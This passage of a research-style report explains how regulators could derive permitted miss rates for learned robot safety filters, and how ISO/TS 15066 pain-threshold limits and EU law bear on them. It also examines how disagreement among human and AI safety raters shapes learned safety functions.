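To turn a limit of this kind into a requirement for a safety filter, a regulator needs three more numbers. Let L be the highest yearly risk of death allowed for one person, A the number of actions the robot proposes near that person in a year, u the share of those actions that are unsafe, and d the probability that an unsafe action kills the person if the filter lets it through. The highest permitted miss rate is then

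m = L / (A × u × d).

Take a home robot and an elderly visitor who spends every day in the house, and assume the following:

- The robot proposes 1,000 actions a day near her, or 365,000 a year.
- One proposed action in 1,000 is unsafe, which makes 365 a year.
- An unsafe action that gets past the filter kills her once in 10,000 times.
- The misses are, on average, no deadlier than the unsafe actions that the filter catches.
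- Whatever the robot does in place of a blocked action is harmless.
- The robot may use up the whole limit by itself.

Without a filter, her yearly risk of death would be about 365/10,000, or 3.65%. HSE's limit for the public is 0.01%, so the filter may miss at most 0.01/3.65, or 0.27%, of the unsafe actions, which is about one a year.

The last column of the next table gives the fewest unsafe examples that Feldman and colleagues' conformal method needs to support each rate.

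| Yearly limit on the risk of death | Permitted miss rate | Unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (workers) | 2.7% | 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 (public) | 0.27% | 364 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (broadly acceptable) | 0.0027% | 36,499 |

The method is designed for about 25 examples, which is too few even for the workers' limit. The public limit would also prevent a lot of useful work, since even the best maze filter blocked 28% of safe actions at a similar miss rate.

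The result is only as accurate as its three inputs. A developer can count the actions from the robot's logs and estimate the unsafe share from labels, but nobody has good data on how often a new kind of robot kills someone after a miss. If one miss in 1,000 is fatal, rather than one in 10,000, the permitted miss rate drops to 0.027%. An injury limit would be easier to check, because injuries are more common than deaths. If a regulator tolerated one injury per person every ten years, and one miss in 100 caused an injury, the permitted miss rate in this house would be 2.7%.

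The assumption about how deadly misses are can also be wrong. In the maze, it would have been wrong if the only deadly obstacle had been the block that the first filter could not detect. A regulator would therefore do better to require a separate miss rate for each serious hazard.

By this calculation, the people who label actions must also be very accurate. Suppose they miss one dangerous action in five, and the filter learns to allow the ones they miss. Even if it catches everything else, 73 dangerous actions a year get through, and the visitor's risk is 73 times the public limit. To keep within that limit, the labellers and the filter together may miss only about one dangerous action in 365. A regulator that sets a limit on harm therefore also needs some check on the labels.

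### How volunteers' pain became a limit on robots

Some public safety limits for robots already come from human judgements. ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists the highest force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. For slow, squeezing contact, the pressure limits come from an experiment in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt.

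Germany's statutory accident insurers, the DGUV, paid for the experiment, and researchers at the University of Mainz carried it out. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that the volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. The researchers tested 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf, in three rounds.

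DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers held the volunteer's body still with equipment such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a rounded plunger, 14 millimetres square, against one point. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons each second (one newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple). The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure first became painful.

Each push of the button was a safety label, much like stopping a robot's run. Unlike most safety instructors, these raters did not have to predict anything or guess how somebody else would feel, yet they still differed widely. At the jaw muscle, the most sensitive tenth reported pain at 9 newtons or less, the median was 15, and the least sensitive tenth reported pain only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger, the corresponding figures were 35, 58 and 102 newtons. DGUV traced most of the variation to differences between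 people. Men and metal workers tolerated more pressure, while age made little difference.

DGUV left it to the ISO committee to decide how to use the results, which meant turning 100 different answers into one limit for each point. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that both ISO/TS 15066 and a DGUV information sheet use the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds.

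A limit at the 75th percentile means that three quarters of the volunteers had already pushed the button to signal pain by the time the pressure reached it. At the jaw muscle, the limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre, but half the volunteers reported pain by 66 and a tenth by 34. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 is meant to keep accidental contact from going beyond the onset of pain. The 75th percentile achieves that for only about a quarter of the people tested.

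The higher percentile can be defended because pain starts well before injury. *A Statistical Model* cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, so a committee could reasonably accept some pain to let robots work faster. But the labels the volunteers supplied could not settle how much risk is tolerable. The committee decided that when it set the threshold.

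The choice of percentile affects how fast a robot may move. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the connection by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and keeping that peak below the limit F gives a highest permitted speed of

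v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H),

where k is the stiffness of the tissue, m_R the robot's effective mass and m_H the effective mass of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 uses 2 kilograms for a forearm. If the robot's effective mass is 8 kilograms, the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 160 newtons, the robot may move at 0.63 metres per second. Halving the force limit would halve the speed, so a committee that chose a lower percentile to protect more sensitive people would also slow the robot down.

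Some specialists object to using pain at all. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, argued that standards should classify injuries by the mechanical stress on the body, because pain is only an effect of that stress. However, the study KAN was discussing found no physical quantity that would give useful limits for every kind of strain and every part of the body. For many strains, researchers did not yet know which quantities mattered, so volunteers' reports of pain were a practical substitute.

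### Doubts about the volunteers and the measurements

The 100 volunteers in DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) were at most representative of healthy working-age adults, although DGUV calls them representative. The group included no children and nobody over 66, and DGUV warned that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

Behrens and Pliske found a different problem when they repeated part of the experiment in Magdeburg on a small control group, using the same kind of apparatus and a plunger of the same shape. For most parts of the body, their volunteers reported pain at much lower pressures than the original volunteers did. The table shows the 75th-percentile limits calculated from each group's answers, in newtons per square centimetre.

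| Body part | Mainz volunteers (used in ISO/TS 15066) | Magdeburg control group |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 110 | 60 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 |
| Palm of the dominant hand | 260 | 70 |
| Middle of the shin | 220 | 210 |

A control group of about ten people is too small to settle the matter alone. But the two groups differed much less in the total force at which they reported pain, which suggests that the gap comes from how the researchers measured or processed the pressure rather than from the Mainz volunteers being less sensitive to pain. Behrens and Pliske add that a South Korean study reached results similar to theirs.

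The Mainz limits are also hard to reconcile with the Magdeburg tests of short impacts. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the jaw can tolerate a slow squeeze of 110 but a quick knock of only 50, although people generally tolerate brief contact better. Behrens and Pliske doubt that the Mainz limits show people's real pain thresholds, and they strongly recommend their own figures for future standards.

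The larger study in *A Statistical Model* covered 112 people and 28 points on the body. The study's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the limit there is an estimate. The study describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because the committee took the limits for impacts and blunt contact from older literature. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so the study gives a formula that adjusts each limit to the share of men in a workforce. Its proposed limits assume 70% men, and a factory that employs mostly women would need lower limits for those parts of the body.

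This improves the measurements but does little to include the people missing from the first sample. The later study also accepted only people of working age and excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or distort the results. An assistant robot in a hospital or home will encounter many of the people both studies left out.

### What the 2025 edition kept

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the new edition repeats the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. So the committee kept the pressure limits more than five years after Behrens and Pliske had recommended replacing them. A revision has begun, and the German standards institute DIN lists a new document on biomechanical thresholds in its website entry *Collaborative safety*, with a starting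 date of 23 June 2025.

Under the 2025 edition, only a particular application can count as collaborative, and that application includes the tool, the task and the workplace. Manufacturers used to sell "collaborative robots", which could suggest that the machine was safe in any job.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes medical and healthcare uses, consumer products, service robots and hazards to members of the public who have access. It therefore does not cover the grandfather's coffee robot or the robot on the pavement. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, including those that give physical assistance. Still, the best-developed contact limits do not protect bystanders, who have the strongest claim to a limit set from outside because they never agreed to the risk.

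### What EU law asks of a safety function that learns

Standards like these are voluntary. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, explains how they gain legal force in Europe. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard under a law, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. The annex matches the standard's clauses to the 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230), which has new rules for machine learning, will replace that directive on 20 January 2027.

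Under the Regulation, a manufacturer may not self-certify a safety component that relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, which is a government-approved independent organisation, must examine the design, check the individual machine or approve the manufacturer's quality system. The same rule applies to a learning safety system built into a machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

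Machines whose control systems evolve in this way must also stay within a defined task and space. They must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from working with the machine, which gives perceived safety some legal weight.

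The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which learned safety filters the term covers. The arm built by Vanc and colleagues turns each new answer from its supervisor into training data, so it fits the term well. A filter that engineers train once and then freeze is harder to classify, because one can argue either that machine learning produced its behaviour or that its behaviour no longer evolves. A manufacturer may also rely on an ordinary force limit as the official safety function and treat the learned filter as an extra. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that practical systems pair learned controllers with fixed limits on speed, force and space.

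The answer also affects how the EU's AI Act treats the filter. The Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI that serves as a safety component of a machine as high-risk if the machinery rules require an outside assessment. A frozen filter that is exempt from that assessment could therefore also fall outside the Act's high-risk category.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the manufacturer to manage how people annotate and label the data, to document the procedure, and to state what the data are supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, free of errors as far as possible, and suited to the place and the people for which the system is meant. A company that trained a hospital robot on labels from its own engineers would have to explain why those labels reflect the danger to patients, and say whether "unsafe" meant likely to injure or likely to frighten.

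The Act sets stricter rules for human oversight of a system in use. The manufacturer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would cover the supervisor of the arm built by Vanc and colleagues, because confirming an alarm is part of overseeing the robot. They would not cover someone who labels recorded frames in an office.

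The Act originally applied these duties to AI in machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a wider revision. Manufacturers need the amended text to know when the duties start and how far they apply directly to machinery.

The two EU laws, ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218-2 do not set a threshold for a learned safety score or a qualification for safety labellers. The AI Act comes closest to setting a threshold, since it requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. It does not give the numbers, so a developer could choose a miss rate of 5% or 0.27% and would have to defend the choice as suitable for the robot's purpose.

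### Slow standards, sharp tools and who sits on the committee

Standards change slowly. According to the trade magazine Drives & Controls, work on ISO/TS 15066 began in 2010, six years before it was published. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey from November 2026, found no standard for the ways a multi-fingered robot hand can pinch or crush.

Learning makes the delay harder to fix. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, point out that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 required experts to assess the finished robot, workplace and task before anyone used them. A worker who teaches a robot a new task changes what the experts assessed. Eder and colleagues suggest doing part of the assessment while the robot is working, with a monitor that checks each action against fixed safety requirements.

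A learned safety filter could be such a monitor. Supporters of public limits can therefore reply that the public rule can state how much harm is tolerable and how to test for it, while developers remain free to change the filter. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would still apply after a company retrains its network. The company would have to repeat the test after each important change, though, and no one has settled which changes are important for a filter that learns every day.

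Force limits also don't cover dangers that depend on the situation. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. A robot can cut someone with a gentle push of a blade or scald them with a gentle tilt of a cup. Shape matters even without a blade. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites impact tests on the upper arm in which the threshold was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but only 168 for a wedge.

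The person's position also matters. In the forearm example, the robot could move at 0.63 metres per second if the arm was free to recoil. If the arm is trapped against a table, its effective mass becomes practically infinite, and the speed limit from the same formula drops to 0.28 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the formula in ISO/TS 15066 does not explicitly include this clamped case. The standard sets lower force limits for slow contact than for brief impacts, but it doesn't change the masses.

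Standards bodies have a partial answer, since a manufacturer or installer must assess the risks of the whole application, including the knife. People's labels can also cover hazards that a table of force limits leaves out. For example, a cook can label a movement unsafe because the blade points at someone, whatever the force. The public force limit would remain the outer limit, and the learned filter would block further actions within it. This works for contact, but a regulator would need a separate outer limit for scalds from spilled coffee, which involve no contact force.

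Critics also suspect that industry dominates the committees. Drives & Controls reports that the drafters of ISO/TS 15066 came from 24 countries and included representatives of robot manufacturers. Their presence doesn't show that they controlled the result, and some evidence suggests they didn't. The accident insurers who paid for the Mainz experiment have to pay for injuries, so they had good reason to want strict limits. An article republished by the finance site ETF Trends adds that early drafts based the limits on the onset of injury and that the committee later changed this to the onset of pain. That change made the robots slower, which manufacturers probably didn't want.

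A more serious complaint is that the people at risk have little visible part in the process. Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, but a technical committee chose the 75th percentile. A worker who wants to read how hard a robot may press on her hand has to buy ISO 10218-2, which costs 227 Swiss francs. Publishing the limits for free, with the percentile and the reasons for choosing it, would at least let her see how much pain the committee had accepted on her behalf.

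## How safety raters disagree and what that does to the learned function

The ISO/TS 15066 committee turned 100 people's pain thresholds into a single limit by choosing a percentile. Engineers who train a safety function on several people's labels also turn many judgements into one limit, but they may never openly choose how much one person's objection counts, because their method of combining the labels already determines it.

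### Errors and differences in tolerance

Raters can disagree because one of them is wrong about what the robot will do, or because they expect the same behavior but differ over whether it is acceptable.

Suppose a robot is about to carry hot soup past a seated man, and the true chance that it will spill some on him is 5%. Three raters each estimate that chance and label the action unsafe if their estimate is above the highest chance they would accept.

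| Rater | Estimated chance of a spill | Highest chance accepted | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 2% | Unsafe |
| Ben | 1% | 2% | Safe |
| Carla | 5% | 10% | Safe |

Ben and Carla give the same label for different reasons. Ben underestimates the danger, while Carla judges it correctly and accepts it. If Ben watches recordings of 100 similar trips and sees five spills, he will probably raise his estimate and change his label. The same recordings would not change Carla's label, because they confirm what she already believed.

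If an instructor told Carla to reject anything above 2%, her label would match Ana's, but it would reflect the instructor's tolerance instead of her own. The worked examples in FluidTest partly had this effect, but the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies kept applying different standards even after training together.

A developer can separate the two causes of disagreement by telling the raters the chance of harm measured in a simulator and asking them to label the action again. Any disagreement that disappears came from errors in estimating that chance, and most of what remains comes from differences in how much risk the raters tolerate.

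Unclear instructions can also divide raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied text safety using 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. Some labelled a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of openly refusing, a case the instructions did not clearly cover.

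Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control when raters misunderstand the task, rewriting the rules when they are vague, and discussing whose view should count when raters' values differ. They add that vague rules and differing values are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a rule often has to take a side. A robotics company would face this problem if it told raters to label "dangerous" actions without saying whether frightening someone counts.

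### When people press stop

The stop-feedback study by Poletti and colleagues gives some idea of how widely people differ in judging whether something is about to go wrong. They showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot heading for a goal among five hazards. Each video lasted 5,000 time steps and contained at most one collision. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step.

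Their answers varied considerably. In the published plots, which cover four of the videos, the stopping times span between about 600 and 2,500 steps, although these ranges also include predictions from the researchers' model.

The model expresses the chance that a rater stops the robot at a given moment as

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−a × D),

where D is the danger the rater expects from that moment on and a is the rater's caution. If D is 0.5, a rater with a = 1 stops the robot 39% of the time, and one with a = 3 stops it 78% of the time. If the danger stays at 0.5 for three successive moments, the first rater still lets the robot continue through all three 22% of the time, and the second only about 1% of the time. More cautious raters therefore tend to stop earlier, even when they expect exactly the same danger.

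D gives less weight to later harm. It is the sum of the expected danger at each future step, with each step's danger multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose the rater expects one unit of danger ten steps from now and none before or after. With a = 1, the chance of a stop is as follows.

| γ | Discounted danger D | Chance of stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 56% |
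| 0.9 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3% |

Raters' errors and their tolerance for danger affect different terms in the formula. A rater who misjudges where the robot is going has the wrong D, and training can correct that. A rater with a higher a is less tolerant of the same danger. γ is harder to classify as error or tolerance, because raters may ignore distant harm either because they don't foresee it or because they trust that there is still time to act.

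One person's stops cannot show how much she is driven by caution and how much by expected danger, because the formula depends only on the product of the two, a × D. Suppose a rater with a = 3 expects a danger of 0.5 and stops the robot 78% of the time. A program that assumes a = 1 will estimate the danger at 1.5, three times what she expected. If she judges half the runs and a rater with a = 1 judges the other half, the program will estimate a danger of about 0.88, although both raters put it at 0.5. Comparing raters on the same runs can show that one is three times as cautious as another, but not which of them has the right amount of caution.

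To compare the formula with the volunteers' answers, Poletti and colleagues kept a at 1 and tried several values of γ. In every video but the second, the median human stopping time was close to the prediction for at least one value of γ. The test is lenient because a different γ could fit each video and because a match at the median does not explain the spread of answers around it.

They also tested whether a program can learn from such stops. After 100 rounds of feedback, it earned about five times as much reward as the best program trained without feedback. But the stops came from a simulated teacher that followed the formula exactly, with fixed values of a = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the test doesn't show how well the program would learn from 100 people whose caution differs.

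### Agreement depends on what raters have to judge

Raters agree far more about harm that has already happened than about danger they have to foresee. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-controlled robots on simulated household tasks, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. Three graduate students watched 100 recordings, each with a description of the possible harm, and said only whether that harm occurred. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.96.

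*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) required more judgement from its raters. Three experts looked at images of robots at work and chose the right response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or taking precautions. For sequences of images, they could also choose to let the robot recover by itself or to call a person. Agreement was good but not complete, and it was higher when two experts only had to check an AI model's answers against reference answers.

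| What the raters had to decide | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a described harm occurred in a recording | 3 | 0.96 |
| Whether an AI model's answer was acceptable, given a reference answer | 2 | 0.98 |
| Which response a single image called for | 3 | 0.84 |
| Which response a sequence of images called for | 3 | 0.81 |
| Whether an instruction would cause danger in a scene built to be clear-cut | 3 | 1.00 |

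The last row is an exception to the pattern. Chang and colleagues asked the same three students whether carrying out an instruction would endanger a person, an animal or property, and the students agreed on all 376 cases. Although that question is about the future, it was easy to answer because none of the cases was borderline. Chang and colleagues had designed 364 of them so that completing the task would always cause harm, for instance by putting a hot pan on a baby, and the other 12 involved no hazard. By contrast, the three researchers' kappa on the difficult road scenes in FluidTest was only 0.71.

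These kappas come from different cases and different numbers of possible answers, so small gaps between them mean little. The raters were graduate students or experts, and a robot's owner and her neighbours might agree less.

### Studies that hide disagreement

Some studies cannot detect disagreement between raters because of how they divide the labelling. In *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 600 recordings of a simulated kitchen robot moving objects. Each labelled three of the six tasks, so no recording had two labels. If one person was much stricter, that person's three tasks would look more dangerous in the data.

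They also removed 80 recordings on which the labellers had written a note. Some were hard to judge because the contact was very light or an object fell only a short way. Others were unsafe in more than one way or in a way the categories did not cover. Of the remaining 520 recordings, 83 (16%) were unsafe. The share for all 600 could be from 14% to 27%, depending on how many of the removed recordings were unsafe. Removing unclear cases makes the labels more consistent, but it leaves a safety function with few examples of the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

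Cui and colleagues removed fewer examples. Human experts and an AI model first reviewed 1,697 examples. Experts then re-examined the 152 that the human and AI reviewers disagreed about or both judged wrong, dropping 65 and revising 71. Their kappas therefore measure agreement on a collection from which some of the most doubtful examples had already been removed.

Raters can also miss a hazard because the recording doesn't show it clearly. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, compared human labels on 240 videos with automatic checks that read positions and forces from the simulator. The checks caught 98.8% of the violations that people had labelled, and people confirmed 95.8% of the violations that the checks reported. But they warn that brief contacts and small violations of clearance are hard to see on video. The checks count a contact of just over 0.1 newtons, about the weight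 of a 10-gram coin, if it lasts for several frames. A rater would need a force reading beside the video to detect such a contact, because more training would not help her see it.

High agreement with automatic checks does not guarantee that reviewers agree with each other. Two reviewers who make different mistakes can each agree closely with the checks but disagree with each other about the few unclear videos.

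Automatic labels remove disagreement between raters, but someone still has to decide how much contact is too much. *WAtcher*, which trains a small network to predict hazards, uses two different limits. Its training labels count any unintended contact with an impulse above 0.005 newton-seconds in one simulation step (an average of 1.25 newtons for four thousandths of a second). Its main test counts only contacts that add up to at least 1 newton-second, such as 10 newtons for a tenth of a second. A light brush against a cup can therefore count as unsafe in training but safe in the test. When two people checked 300 of the automatic labels against video, their agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.90, and most disagreements were about grazing contacts.

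### How a threshold becomes a voting rule

The simplest way to use several raters is to put all their labels into one data set and train one safety function on it. Suppose three raters watch a robot arm pass a person at various distances. One requires at least 10 centimetres of clearance, another 20 and the third 40, and each applies their own rule without error. If they label the same passes, a well-trained function will learn the share of raters who call each pass safe.

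| Clearance | Who calls it safe | Pooled safety score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Nobody | 0 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 15 cm | The 10 cm rater | 0.33 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 30 cm | The 10 cm and 20 cm raters | 0.67 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 50 cm | Everyone | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

At 30 centimetres the score is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 allows the pass and a threshold of 0.9 blocks it. A threshold of 0.3 lets any one rater approve a pass, 0.5 requires a majority, and 0.9 requires everyone to agree. The developer who sets the threshold therefore decides how many raters must approve a pass, even if she thinks she is only setting how confident the filter should be.

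The score also depends on how many labels each rater gives. If the 40 cm rater supplies 600 of 1,000 labels and the others supply 200 each, all spread over the same distances, the score at 30 cm falls from 0.67 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would then block the pass, even though no rater's judgement has changed. A company that pays raters per label could unintentionally give its fastest rater the most influence over the robot.

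A pooled score is the share of raters who accept a pass. A pass scores 0.67 if two of three raters accept it, even if all three agree that its chance of hurting someone is one in a thousand. A pass with a 5% chance of contact scores 1 if everyone accepts it. A developer who applies the cost rule to these scores would treat the share of raters who object as the probability of harm, and would put that probability at one in three for the first pass.

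Labeling errors also distort the score. If each rater randomly mislabels 10% of harmless passes as unsafe, even a harmless pass will score about 0.9, and a threshold of 0.95 would block everything. Strict thresholds therefore work only if the labels contain few errors.

### What each way of combining raters does at 30 centimetres

Under a *majority vote*, the developer gives each pass the label that most raters chose, then trains the function on those labels. The pass at 30 centimetres becomes "safe", and the boundary moves to 20 centimetres. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 both allow the pass, because its score is 1. The 40 cm rater's objection is no longer in the data, so a stricter filter cannot recover it.

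Majority voting reduces independent errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. It also can't settle a difference in tolerance, because the outcome depends on which raters vote. If the 10 cm rater left and a second person who wants 40 cm joined, the majority would block the pass.

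*Reliability weighting* gives more influence to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for cases in which several clinicians assess the same patient. It needs no correct answers from outside and works like this:

1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Estimate how often each rater misses a case that is provisionally unsafe, and how often each raises a false alarm on one that is provisionally safe.
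3. Recalculate the probable answer for each case, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the three raters label 60 passes spread evenly between 0 and 60 centimetres. The majority calls the 20 closest passes unsafe and the other 40 safe. The 20 cm rater always agrees with the majority, so the method gives this rater an error rate of zero. It treats the 10 cm rater as missing half of the unsafe passes, and the 40 cm rater as raising false alarms on half of the safe ones. The answers then stop changing, and the method classifies the pass at 30 centimetres as safe with near certainty.

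However, none of the raters made an error. Reliability weighting assumes that each case has one true answer and that disagreement comes from mistakes, so it treats a rater's tolerance as unreliability. It is appropriate when raters predict whether the arm will touch the person, which has a true answer, but not when they decide how much clearance she deserves.

With *separate models*, the developer trains one safety function on each rater's labels, and the three functions set the boundary at 10, 20 and 40 centimetres. At 30 centimetres, two allow the pass and one blocks it, so the disagreement remains visible. If the robot is alone with one of the raters, it can use that person's function, as with the personal filters in SECURE. In a shared room, someone still has to decide which function applies. Separate models also need more labels. With the conformal method of Feldman and colleagues, a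 5% miss rate requires at least 19 unsafe examples, so three separately calibrated functions would need at least 57.

Oesterling and colleagues show how modelling each rater separately can help explain a disagreement. They describe each text by the topics and behaviour it contains, such as "mentions a weapon", and learn a short list of rules that reproduces one rater's labels, so that two raters' rules can be compared directly. In one check, they told an AI model to label as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The rules unique to Alice's list were about drugs, and those unique to Bob's were about weapons. For five AI raters, such lists predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly.

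A robotics team could try the same with clearance, speed and the direction of a blade. The rules might show that the 40 cm rater objects only when the arm is moving quickly, in which case the team could slow the arm instead of arguing about distance.

The rule *block if anyone objects* puts the boundary at 40 centimetres, so the robot may not make the pass at 30. On pooled labels, this is the same as any threshold above 0.67. The rule protects the least tolerant person and also catches dangers that most raters overlook. If three raters each miss 20% of dangers independently, all three miss a given danger less than 1% of the time.

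But the rule also lets a single mistaken objection block a safe action. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of safe actions, and these mistakes are independent, three raters together block 14% of safe actions, ten block 40% and twenty block 64%. Adding raters would make the robot steadily less useful, even if they all had the same tolerance.

A developer could reduce this problem by counting only consistent objections. The 40 cm rater objects to every closer pass, while a rater who makes a mistake objects to one pass and accepts the next one like it. Oesterling and colleagues propose a similar method for text, adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the rules learned from majority labels. The combined model flags whatever any of these groups regularly finds harmful, without acting on every inconsistent label.

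The 30 cm pass also suggests reducing rater errors before setting the limit. Developers can do this by having raters predict contact and checking their predictions in a simulator. Majority voting and reliability weighting make sense at this stage. Whoever has the authority to set the limit can then choose between 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, knowing what each choice means. If the developer merges the labels at the start, the person setting the limit sees only a score of 0.67 and cannot tell whether it reflects a mistake or an objection.

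### Differences between groups, from image and text safety

A large enough pool of raters would roughly represent everyone if tolerance varied only from person to person, but if it also varies between groups, the result depends on whom the company recruits. The best evidence on this comes from studies of AI-generated images and text, not robots.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). For each image they saw, raters said how harmful it was to them and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

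| Group | Average harm to the rater | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Average ratings barely differed by age. The gap between women and men was 0.23 points when raters answered for themselves and 0.09 when they answered for others. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20. If robot raters behave similarly, "Would you feel safe here?" will produce more disagreement than "Is this safe for people?" A company that wants consistent labels might prefer the second question, but it would learn less about who feels unsafe around the robot.

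People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Average agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Even Black raters, the most cohesive of the broad groups, agreed with one another only about a tenth more than with everyone else. One woman and one man on a panel therefore cannot represent women and men in general.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the public's ratings of images with those of experts trained on a company's safety policy, using five experts per image. The experts often passed images that the public considered biased or stereotyped, but they were more troubled than the public by many violent images. They had learned the policy's priorities in training, so they also overlooked harms that it didn't cover.

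In the text study, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups rated some conversations unsafe that the overall majority rated safe. Training on majority labels would erase those objections. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues caution that such patterns do not show that a person's background causes their judgement, and that nobody should use them to predict an individual's judgement.

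These figures may not carry over directly to robots. Groups have less reason to differ about physical outcomes, such as whether a gripper hits a glass, because those don't depend on who is watching. How closely a robot may follow someone down a corridor at night is more like the questions in the image study, and for judgements of that kind the choice of raters could matter as much as the threshold.

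### AI models as safety raters

AI models disagree with one another, as human raters do, so whoever picks one model to label everything also picks how strict the labels will be. Using a single model would still be cheap, and developers could avoid disagreement among human raters.

*WAtcher* tested ten general-purpose models on 300 robot actions, 100 of them hazardous. Each model received the current camera images, the robot's position and its upcoming commands, then estimated the probability of a hazard. An estimate of at least 0.5 counted as a warning. The models ranged from permissive to alarmist, as these five show.

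| AI model | Hazardous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 71% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 33% |

Part of this variation looks like a difference in tolerance. Given a random hazardous action and a random safe one, Kimi K3 gives the hazardous one the higher estimate 81% of the time, the highest rate of the ten models. It flagged only 48% of the hazards because many of its estimates for them fell below the 0.5 cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more hazards but also cause more false alarms.

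The rest is error, which no cut-off can remove. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe actions allowed, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest of the ten, at 73.0%, and the best possible cut-off would have raised that only to 73.3%.

Averaging the ten models' estimates did not help either, giving a balanced accuracy of 69.0%, below that of the best single model. Of the 100 hazards, 26 were each missed by at least eight of the ten models. If the models had kept their individual detection rates but made unrelated mistakes, that number would have been only about 4. A majority vote among AI models would therefore repeat many of their errors and make them look like consensus.

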